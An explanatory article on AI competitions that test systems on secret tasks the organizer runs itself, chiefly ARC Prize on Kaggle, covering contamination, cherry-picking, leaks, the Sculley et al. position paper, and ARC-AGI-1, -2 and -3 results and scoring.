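# Competitions that test AI systems on withheld tasks under the organizer's control

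## What the organizer withholds and controls, and why

Some AI competitions keep their tasks secret until testing, and the organizer runs every entry itself. ARC Prize uses puzzles on coloured grids, the AI Mathematical Olympiad uses competition mathematics, and the Konwinski Prize used bug reports from real software projects. All three have used Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a given problem in a limited time. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025).

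A held-out task is a test task that entrants and their systems have not seen before the scored run. A test is organizer-controlled when the body that sets the tasks, rather than the developer, runs the entry, fixes the conditions and records the score. Secrecy and control serve different purposes, and a test with neither shows most clearly why both are needed.

### When developers test their own models

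Developers usually test their own models on a published benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, and announce the score. An advantage of this is that anyone can download the tasks and repeat the test. But the tasks may be in the model's training data, and nobody outside the company sees the runs it chose not to report.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, and it can inflate the model's score. For example, a model with an even chance of solving each task in a hypothetical 100-task benchmark would score about 50 in a single run. If 20 of those tasks had been on a website with their answers, and the model had memorized them because the site was in its training data, it would solve all 20 instead of about 10. Its expected score would rise to 60.

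Cherry-picking means reporting only the favourable runs, settings, tasks or contests out of a larger number tried, and it can inflate a score even without contamination. A clean model's score varies by luck from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5 points. A developer who runs the test ten times, perhaps with small changes of wording that make no real difference, can expect the best score to be near 58, and is cherry-picking if they publish only that one. If the model has also memorized 20 answers, the best of ten runs comes to about 67, and the developer could announce that score without saying anything false, although the model's real ability is still 50.

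Something like the first half of this example happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from public Python projects that developers had used since 2024 to show how well their models write software. OpenAI, which had compiled the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description never clearly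 asked for, and the model's written reasoning recalled the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI did not calculate how many points contamination had added to the models' scores. Its reviewers also audited 138 hard tasks and found faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

Settings can move a score much further than luck does. Developers can choose their own harness, the software that feeds a model the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. OpenAI reported one example in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It disclosed what it had changed, but the size of the effect shows how much a developer can influence a score by choosing the conditions.

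### One entry, from upload to published code

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs a yearly contest with nearly every feature of this format. Each task in its ARC-AGI-2 track is a puzzle in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

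A team builds its solver on puzzles that the foundation has made public. Because the team has not seen the test questions, it submits code to Kaggle instead of answers, in a runnable document called a notebook. Kaggle supplies only sample data in advance and swaps in the real test set when the team submits. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for Kaggle competitors, attributes this arrangement to the wish to stop entrants from studying the test data. Contests of this kind are called code competitions, and the organizer runs each program offline, on fixed hardware and within a fixed time.

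ARC Prize's 2026 rules allow no internet access during the run, which rules out any entry that calls GPT or Claude over the network. Its documentation also lists only a few processors and reserves the largest for the separate ARC-AGI-3 track. DrivenData, which also hosts such contests, says it runs entrants' code itself so that sponsors can rule out solutions too slow or too large to be useful, and so that entrants cannot label the test data by hand.

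The program makes two guesses for each test grid. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, it earns a point if either guess exactly matches the right answer. Its score is the average over all the test grids.

During a Kaggle competition, teams see their scores on a public leaderboard, which Kaggle computes on different tasks from those that decide the prizes. Kaggle also computes a private score for each submission on the deciding tasks but, as Bönisch and Losaria explain, keeps it hidden until the contest is over. Otherwise teams could use the scores to tune their entries to the quirks of the hidden test, which is called adaptive overfitting. They already do this with the public leaderboard. In the M5 contest, where teams forecast Walmart's daily sales, many multiplied their forecasts by something like 1.02 or 1.05 because sales had always risen in June. Sales did not follow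 that pattern in June 2016, the month used for the final scores. Some of the top hundred teams dropped a long way, and others who had left their forecasts alone climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. That was an extreme case. Across all Kaggle contests, Bönisch and Losaria put the average difference between a public and a private score at 5–10% of the range of the public scores.

ARC ranks entries on its private set, which consists of test tasks that never leave the organizer's own machines. Since 2025, ARC Prize has required entrants to share their solutions after entries close and before they see their final scores, so that nobody can see a good score and then decide to keep the method secret. A team in line for a prize is disqualified if it will not publish its solution. Entries for 2026 closed on 2 November, and the foundation announced the results on 4 December. According to Faisal (2026),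 in *ARC Prize 2026*, all the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

A closed model cannot go through this procedure because its maker does not hand over the program. To test one, the organizer has to send the tasks to the maker's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a separate set of unpublished tasks for this purpose, which it calls the semi-private set. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize makes each company agree to retain none of the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year so that old tasks matter less as they become exposed. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. It still concedes "the possibility of limited leakage over time".

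### The "gold standard" argument

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should treat the anti-cheating practices of competitions as the measure of rigour for all testing of generative AI. All eleven authors worked at Kaggle, which is owned by Google, a developer of AI models, and they disclose this connection. Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence is the experience of people who have run contests for more than a decade. That experience is good evidence about how tests go wrong, but weaker evidence that contests are better than every other kind of test.

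The argument starts with how researchers tested AI before language models. A researcher took labelled examples, trained a model from scratch on one part and tested it on the rest. Both parts were drawn at random from the same source (statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed), so any correlations the model learned in training would also appear in the test. The test score was therefore a reasonable estimate of how the model would do on further examples from that source. Researchers reused the same test sets in thousands of papers, and to the authors' surprise this did little harm. When another group collected new images for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

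This scheme fails for language models because their training data is so large that it is very hard to say what was in it. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tested, open or proprietary, could give detailed information about the contents of standard test sets from Kaggle. People also hope these models will be competent at tasks they have never seen, not just at further examples of the same sort. Sculley and colleagues call this novelty-based generalization. A test of it should contain nothing too similar to what the system has already seen.

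The paper does not specify how similar a test problem can be to those in the training data. This is a weakness, because a problem with new wording can still be solved by a method that appears many times in that data. The main point still holds: good tests of reasoning, like riddles, tend to be hard to solve and easy to check, but they don't test reasoning if the solver has already seen the answer.

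One blunt proposal is to count a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it "over the wire" to a model. This is not an accusation that companies train on test questions. Many providers let customers switch off prompt storage, but the tester then has to trust the provider not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the data to keep storage switched off every time.

That worry became concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic began to keep all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days to support its safety work, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out. The ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed unpublished tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for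 Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic withdrew the requirement less than three months after launching the models, and ARC Prize's *Results* page now has scores for Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November. By the rule of Sculley and colleagues, the tasks behind those scores still count as leaked. The foundation's practice is a compromise, but without some such compromise nobody outside the companies could test closed models on secret tasks. Sculley and colleagues seem to see the difficulty, since they suggest a standard under which makers of such models would promise not to collect or train on data that may appear in evaluations.

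Sculley and colleagues accept a drawback of this rule, which is that nobody else can repeat a test that may not be published. They think that reproducibility and robustness (by which they mean confidence that a result does not come from a leak) conflict, much as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and they choose robustness. Others can still repeat the procedure with new tasks each time, but a score then describes how a model performed on one date rather than a permanent fact about the model.

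Competitions suit tests that depend on new tasks because hundreds or thousands of teams work on the same problem in parallel. The hidden tasks are new to all of them, and their scores can be compared directly. In ordinary research, one group publishes its idea and another group tries the next idea some months later, when the tasks are no longer new. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' technical report, counts 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC contest. It adds that so many independent attempts amount to reproducing results in real time, which makes up for some of the reproducibility the organizers have given up.

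### Where new tasks come from

All this depends on a supply of tasks that are really new, and Sculley and colleagues name three ways to get them.

- **Tasks written for the contest.** For the AI Mathematical Olympiad an international team of mathematicians wrote fresh problems, which are safe as long as the writers keep them secret and do not unwittingly repeat old ones.
- **Answers that do not yet exist.** The organizer asks about something nobody has measured and marks the entries when the measurements come in, as CAFA 5 did with the functions of proteins.
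- **Data collected after entries close.** The organizer freezes the entries and then gathers the test, as the Konwinski Prize did with three months of new software issues.

Writing new tasks is the quickest of the three methods, but it relies on people keeping the tasks secret. The other two require no secrecy while teams are building their entries, but their results take months.

### Leaks in careful contests

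Contamination is only one form of leakage, which is any way an entry gains information about the test that it should not have. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent the other forms, and the best evidence for this comes from Kaggle's history.

In a contest for the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, teams had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organizers had hidden in real radio telescope recordings. The data gave away the answers in two ways. First, the organizers had processed the files in order of class, signal or no signal, and had not reset the timestamps, so competitors could separate the classes by when each file was made. The second leak was much subtler. The organizers had tried to match the false signals to the background in average and spread, but the code that made the signals stored numbers with 16 bits, while the background recordings used 32. The rounding left tiny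 differences in average and spread that were enough to tell the classes apart without searching for the signals themselves.

The LANL Earthquake Prediction challenge did not keep its test data fully secret, because a research paper had already described the data with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and benefited from it. In a contest on advertising fraud, the data was sorted by mistake so that, among events with the same timestamp, the fraudulent or otherwise "positive" ones always came last. Shuffling does not always prevent leaks. In a contest to predict how long AI programs take to run, the organizers shuffled two portions of the data with the same random seed, and teams discovered that using the order of one improved their score on the other.

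Sculley and colleagues stress that competent and careful people ran these contests, and they recommend paranoia. Running the code offline would not have prevented the timestamp or rounding leaks, because the program has to read the test files and can use any flaws in them. Sculley and colleagues argue that with thousands of teams at work, someone finds a leak quickly and the news spreads. That may be true, but their list can include only leaks that became known, and a team competing for money has a reason to keep quiet about a leak it finds, at least until the deadline.

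### Objections and replies

Sculley and colleagues argue that a fixed benchmark is effectively used up once it is public, whereas in a competition everyone gets the tasks before they have had a chance to spread. They are answering the objection, one of several they discuss, that the present system works because researchers already provide a steady stream of new tasks by releasing benchmarks almost every day.

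Another complaint is that a deadline shuts out good work that arrives late. They reply that whenever they have combined the submissions to a contest into one joint prediction, it has done little or no better than the top entries, which suggests to them that the contest had already got nearly everything out of the data. But this only shows that the submitted entries had little to add to one another. It doesn't show how much an idea that needed another six months would have added.

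Benchmarks designed to resist leaks are a more serious rival to competitions. On LMArena, members of the public type in whatever they like, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, so new questions never run out. The authors call this a strong step, but they doubt that an anonymous crowd can supply the novelty and rigour that specialists can put into a contest. LiveBench renews its questions every week from recent news and research papers, but it fails their rule because that material is on the internet before the test begins.

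Sculley and colleagues defend independent tests against the view that academic testing has had its day and only performance in real use counts. They agree that highly specialized applications have to be tested on the job. But they argue that the field learns why one model does better than another from controlled comparisons that everyone can read, whereas only the company learns from a private trial. They also give an example of a contest result that held up outside the contest. Competitors in the OpenVaccine challenge took four weeks to make a 25% improvement in predicting how fast the molecules in mRNA vaccines break down, and the hosts later confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer molecules than any in the contest data. This is a single case that Sculley and colleagues chose themselves, and they say that how well contest results match real-world performance still needs study.

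## ARC Prize: hidden grid puzzles on Kaggle, 2020 to 2026

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns skills it was not designed or trained for. Kaggle contests used it in 2020 and 2024, and used a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and 2026.

### A small puzzle

An ARC task typically has three solved examples, called demonstration pairs, and one or more test grids. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. People see coloured squares, while a language model usually receives the same grid as rows of digits. In this made-up example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

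```
          input          output

Pair 1    3 3 0 0 0      6 6 0 0 0
          3 0 0 0 3      6 0 0 0 3
          0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0

Pair 2    3 0 0 0 0      3 0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 3 3      0 0 0 6 6
          0 0 0 3 3      0 0 0 6 6

Test      3 0 0 3 0          ?
          0 0 3 3 3
          0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first pair, the green shape on the left turns magenta and the lone green cell on the right stays green. Two rules would explain this: recolour the shape on the left, or the larger shape. In the second pair, the larger shape is on the right and still turns magenta, so the rule must be about size. In the test grid, the four-cell shape should turn magenta and the single cell in the corner should stay green. A solver that recoloured only three of the four cells would get no credit for that answer.

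Real tasks are usually harder than this one, but they don't require more background knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the knowledge they require "Core Knowledge", such as the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic with whole numbers, which children acquire before about age four. Every task has a different rule, and the organizers aim to prevent anyone from preparing for any of them in advance.

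### The sets, the people and the computer

Both versions have public tasks for building and checking a solver, plus a semi-private set and a private set. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper about one solver, gives the set sizes for the newer version.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 |
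| Semi-private | 100 | 120 |
| Private | 100 | 120 |

Two people attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers recruited members of the public with no special expertise. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the final sets include only tasks that at least two people solved.

The organizers conclude that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but a typical person might score lower. They chose the tasks partly because people could solve them, and a task that eight out of ten people failed could still have qualified. A score of 90% is therefore not evidence that a program does worse than people.

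Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that a Kaggle entry in 2026 is limited to four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and twelve hours of running time. One run covers all 240 semi-private and private tasks, or about 340 test grids by their estimate.

The background notes to the Manifold prediction market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* give a compute limit of about $0.42 per task, or roughly $50 for 120 tasks. If the $50 instead covers a full run of 240 tasks, each task costs about $0.21, which may explain the organizers' figure of $0.20 per task for the 2025 winner.

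### From 20% to 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1

The winner of Kaggle's first ARC contest, in 2020, scored about 20% on the private set using program synthesis. Such a solver has a library of small grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring. It tries combinations until one turns every demonstration input into the right output, then runs that combination on the test grid. It could solve the puzzle above if its library included "find the largest shape" and "recolour", but it fails whenever a rule needs an operation its programmers did not think of.

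Progress was slow after that. Language models grew by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, but the best ARC score was still only about 34%.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran its first contest in 2024, with a target score of 85%. ARC Prize (2024) reports 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. MindsAI had the year's highest score on the private set, 55.5%, but did not publish its solution. First prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Under the rule the foundation introduced in 2025, MindsAI would have had to decide, before seeing its final score, whether to publish.

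The ARChitects fine-tuned a language model to write out grids as text. For each hidden task, their program trained the model a little further on that task's demonstration pairs, a technique called test-time training. It then gathered likely answers and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one when the puzzle was rotated or reflected. A correct answer should remain probable in every orientation, whereas a lucky guess may not. Unlike the 2020 winner, the model did not rely on a list of operations written in advance.

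ARC Prize also kept a second leaderboard that year, on which entrants could use the internet and commercial models. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports a score of 53.6% for an entry built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 in fees to model providers for 500 tasks, or $20 per task. The organizers were surprised that scores on this leaderboard stayed close to those on Kaggle, even though its entrants had a thousand times the compute budget.

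This seemed to show that extra computing power did little for ARC without new ideas. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored roughly 75–88% on ARC-AGI-1 with a large amount of compute. Because o3-preview combined a new idea with so much compute, the result does not show how much either contributed.

### How a hidden set wears out

By 2024 the organizers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Entrants had never seen the tasks, but each score revealed a little about them.

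Suppose a team adds a new operation to its solver, and its score on the 100 hidden tasks rises from 30 to 31. One of those tasks probably needs the operation, so the team keeps it. The team drops another operation that leaves the score unchanged, although it might have helped on different tasks. After hundreds of such choices, the solver is better suited to these 100 tasks than to new ones of the same kind. This adaptive overfitting can happen without anyone leaking a task.

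It is unclear how much this inflated the 2024 scores. Running the old winning entries on 100 new tasks of equal difficulty could show the size of the effect. Their results on ARC-AGI-2 cannot, because the organizers deliberately made those tasks harder.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses more complex rules. The public leaderboard now uses the semi-private set, so tuning a solver to those scores helps a team win only if the changes also work on the private tasks. The organizers also matched the difficulty of the sets, so a much lower score on the private set is more likely to result from tuning or luck than from harder tasks.

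The 2025 contest gives some idea of the size of these drops. An undated ranking on the *ARC Prize 2025* page, apparently made during the contest, lists three teams that also finished in the top five. The ARChitects fell from 16.94% in that ranking to 16.53% in the final one, MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. NVARC, the winner, reported 27.64% on hidden tasks and scored 24.03% on the private set.

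All four scores fell, although chance alone should have raised some of them. Tuning and keeping whichever run scored best probably both contributed. But four teams are a small sample, and they may have changed their entries in the meantime. Giotto.ai, which led the earlier ranking with 27.08%, is not among the prizewinners. That doesn't prove that its score fell sharply, since a team also had to publish its solution to win a prize.

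Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private set's 120 tasks in 2026, which shows how much a single team can learn from the set. Scores from repeated runs of an unchanged solver based on NVARC's model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Five runs of their improved version averaged 33.06%, and the best scored 34.86%. They give both numbers, but a team that published only its best score would have gained almost two points from luck.

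### 2025: a small model wins with 24%

Scores fell sharply on the harder tasks. About as many teams entered in 2025 as the year before, but only the top three scored above 10% on the private set. NVARC, a team made up of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, won with 24.03%.

NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 method. It trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 3.26 million examples, many of them artificial puzzles. During the contest run, the program trained a small set of additional weights for each hidden task. The ARChitects came second with a different type of model, which fills in a whole grid and revises it repeatedly instead of writing the cells in order.

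The foundation gives separate prizes for papers because a good idea may not get the highest score. The top paper of 2025 introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prizewinning paper described CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the most compact description of that puzzle. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Neither system could have won first place on Kaggle, but both suggest that a program can solve some of these puzzles without training on internet text.

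### 2026: four teams pass 85%

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set, with Tufa Labs in second place. On 120 tasks, 85% is 102 solved and 91.25% is 109.5 (a solver can earn half credit on a task by getting one of two test grids right). The ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, and people submitted 708 papers, up from 90 in 2025.

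Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not explain how each winner combined them. Symbolic reasoning here means working with explicit rules or programs, which a solver can check against the demonstration pairs. Test-time adaptation means adjusting the solver to each new task, as the winners of 2024 and 2025 did.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a symbolic solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. It gets through all 240 hidden tasks on Kaggle in under five minutes, so Case and Danger used the remaining hours to run NVARC's 2025 solver too. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard,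 well below the winners.

Nguyen and Trinh tried three models that anyone can download, including NVARC's own and Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. On Kaggle's four processors, the Qwen model can write about 21 million tokens (pieces of words) in twelve hours. That is about 62,000 for each test grid, enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two.

They therefore had the program start the long first attempt at every grid before beginning any second attempts, and cut off reasoning that exceeded a limit. After each answer, the model also wrote a short Python program for the rule. If this Python program reproduced all the demonstrations, its output could serve as the second guess, and such guesses were usually right. The score on the semi-private set rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the improvement came from this procedure rather than from the extra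 training the model had also received.

Their third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was too large for the processors to run efficiently. It has 125 billion parameters, divided into "experts", and uses only 6 billion of them for any one token. They removed the experts that mattered least for these puzzles, cutting the number in each layer from 512 to 296. The freed memory let the program work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, it scored 56.67%.

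Better open models explain part of the rise since 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private set without the twelve-hour limit or Nguyen and Trinh's changes, and it scored 42.4%, well above NVARC's winning score. But Nguyen and Trinh's best entry still finished almost 35 points below Chen's, so the winners must have done something more than Nguyen and Trinh did.

The terms of the Grand Prize are easy to misread. Under the 2025 rules, up to five teams would have shared it, and only if they passed 85% on the private set. In a draft for 2026, ARC Prize said that this would be the last official Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2, and that the Grand Prize would therefore go to the top score. The final rules from ARC Prize instead split $700,000 three ways:

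- **$275,000 in Progress Prizes** for the eight highest scores, with $75,000 for first place.
- **$275,000 for the Grand Prize**, which goes to the best write-up of a solution. Judges mark it from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria and take the average.
- **$150,000 as a bonus** for reaching 85%.

So passing 85% did not by itself win the Grand Prize, although Faisal describes that score as unlocking it. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the Grand Prize went to Chen, who also had the highest score. Under the rules, the bonus was for the "first eligible solution" above 85%, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. He puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000, including money from the paper track.

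### Kaggle entries and larger commercial systems

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because many systems score higher when more money is spent on each puzzle. Costs differ partly because some models reason for longer. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

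The table compares some results on ARC-AGI-2. Costs for the 2026 Kaggle entries are upper limits taken from the compute cap.

| System | Year | Hidden set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (Kaggle winner) | 2025 | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no time limit | 2026 | Semi-private | 42.4% | $0.45 |
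| Nguyen and Trinh's best entry | 2026 | Semi-private | 56.67% | up to $0.42 |
| Fields Model (Kaggle winner) | 2026 | Private | 91.25% | up to $0.42 |

In 2025 the commercial systems were more accurate but cost more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points higher than NVARC at four times the price. Poetiq, an AI company, then built a harness in which the model repeatedly revises its answers. This added 23 points but multiplied the cost by 38. Poetiq says the same method worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per task.

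The 2026 Kaggle winner scored far higher than any of these systems at a small fraction of Poetiq's cost. The commercial results in the table are a year older, however, so this doesn't mean that small offline programs have overtaken commercial models. The costs are also not quite comparable, because a company's price per token has to cover more than electricity and hardware, while the Kaggle figure leaves out everything a team spent before it submitted its program.

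Qwen3.8-27B allows a closer comparison, since both the foundation and Nguyen and Trinh tested it on the same tasks in the same year. It scored 42.4% with no time limit and 44.03% in the offline contest with Nguyen and Trinh's changes. Careful engineering seems to have made up for the limits on time and hardware. However, the 44.03% comes from a single run by a team that had many chances to learn what worked on those tasks.

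### What models know about ARC before the test

Keeping tasks secret protects against the simplest kind of contamination. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites an analysis by Poetiq in which many language models did much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The most likely explanation is that the public tasks, or discussions of them, were in the models' training data.

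But keeping the puzzles secret does not stop a model from learning what ARC puzzles are like in general. The organizers noticed this in 2025 while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or say which colour each digit stood for. Yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

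*ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. This is convincing, since a model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary colour code correctly. But the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019 along with many people's solutions and explanations. All the puzzles use the same colours, so knowing the code isn't evidence that Google had seen the secret tasks. The organizers say they cannot tell whether the overfitting they suspect was accidental or intentional.

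They also cannot say how many points it was worth. Knowing that 3 means green is not enough to solve a puzzle in which green shapes turn magenta. But a model that has seen thousands of ARC puzzles may also have learned which kinds of rules the puzzles tend to use, such as "recolour the largest shape", and would then have fewer possibilities to try. The organizers think this helps when the public and hidden tasks are too alike, even if no hidden task has leaked. One way to estimate the effect would be to give a model the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar form, such as with letters in place of digits, and see how far its score falls, although this would miss any benefit from knowing the typical rules.

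Nguyen and Trinh provide some indirect evidence. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 artificial tasks from 12,000 rules, but no version trained on these did better than the one trained on real tasks. Perhaps the real puzzles had something in common that the artificial ones lacked. The artificial grids were larger, for instance, and only 10% of their outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had already trained on millions of ARC-like examples, so the gain of almost 3 points is weak evidence of how much a general model like Gemini benefits.

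The Kaggle rules allow all of this, and the organizers publish training tasks so that teams can learn from them. But it weakens the claim that nobody can prepare for ARC. A high score on the private set shows that a program can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind. In 2025 the organizers concluded that the format had to change, and in ARC-AGI-3 they replaced it with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

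## ARC-AGI-3: unseen games, and one model with two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, in March 2026. Members of the public had finished every game without instructions, while the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By December one model had scored 100%, but it scored 70.3% when the foundation connected it to the games through different software.

### A game without instructions

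The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Some games use only a few of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, stresses that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A language model gets the same short prompt for every game, which says only that it is playing a game and should try to win, and explains how to reply. After each action, it receives the new grid as text and the current level number. Models also don't know how the foundation will score them, according to OpenAI, so they have no particular reason to avoid wasting moves.

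In a public game called cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to copy a pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it. A new player has to find all this out by pressing keys and watching what happens.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned with something new. In the game ar25, pieces move as mirror images of each other, and the second level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

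The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Apart from the easy first levels, random play was supposed to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

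The foundation published 25 of the games to show the format. It kept 55 as a semi-private set for testing commercial models and another 55 as a private set for the Kaggle contest. The hidden games mostly work differently from the public ones, because with the earlier grid puzzles a model could prepare for the hidden tasks by practising on thousands of similar ones.

It is less clear which games are harder. The technical paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This is consistent with the paper, but one model's scores are not enough to settle the question.

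### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needed. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished by number of actions, fewest first, and uses the upper median as its human baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third-best result.

The score for a level is the human baseline's action count divided by the system's, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more.

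Here is a made-up game with six levels.

| Level (= weight) | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 115% | 4.60 |
| 5 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 7.60, so the system scores 7.60/21, or 36.2%, on this game. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

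On level 4 the system used half as many actions as the baseline, which would score 400% without a cap. The paper's text caps the score for each level at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. (The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% and raise the score for this game to 39.5%.) A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/21 or 47.6%.

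On level 5 the foundation stopped the system after five times the human number of actions, mainly to save money. Stopping there makes little difference to the score, because a system that finished at that point would get only (1/5)², or 4%, for the level.

A score of 25% can therefore mean that a system finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline. A score of 100% doesn't represent an average person, because the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish the level and, as with ARC-AGI-2, two successful people were enough for a game to qualify. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

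### The Kaggle contest

The foundation first tried the format in a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, a team from the AI company Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%. Its program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up's program mapped the positions it had encountered. Both programs searched for a win by exploring as much of each game as they could.

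The 2026 contest offered $850,000, of which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets aside $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%. The foundation also offered two milestone prizes for the best open-source entries so far, to encourage teams to share their work before the contest ended. The first, worth $37,500, went to the top three entries at the end of June.

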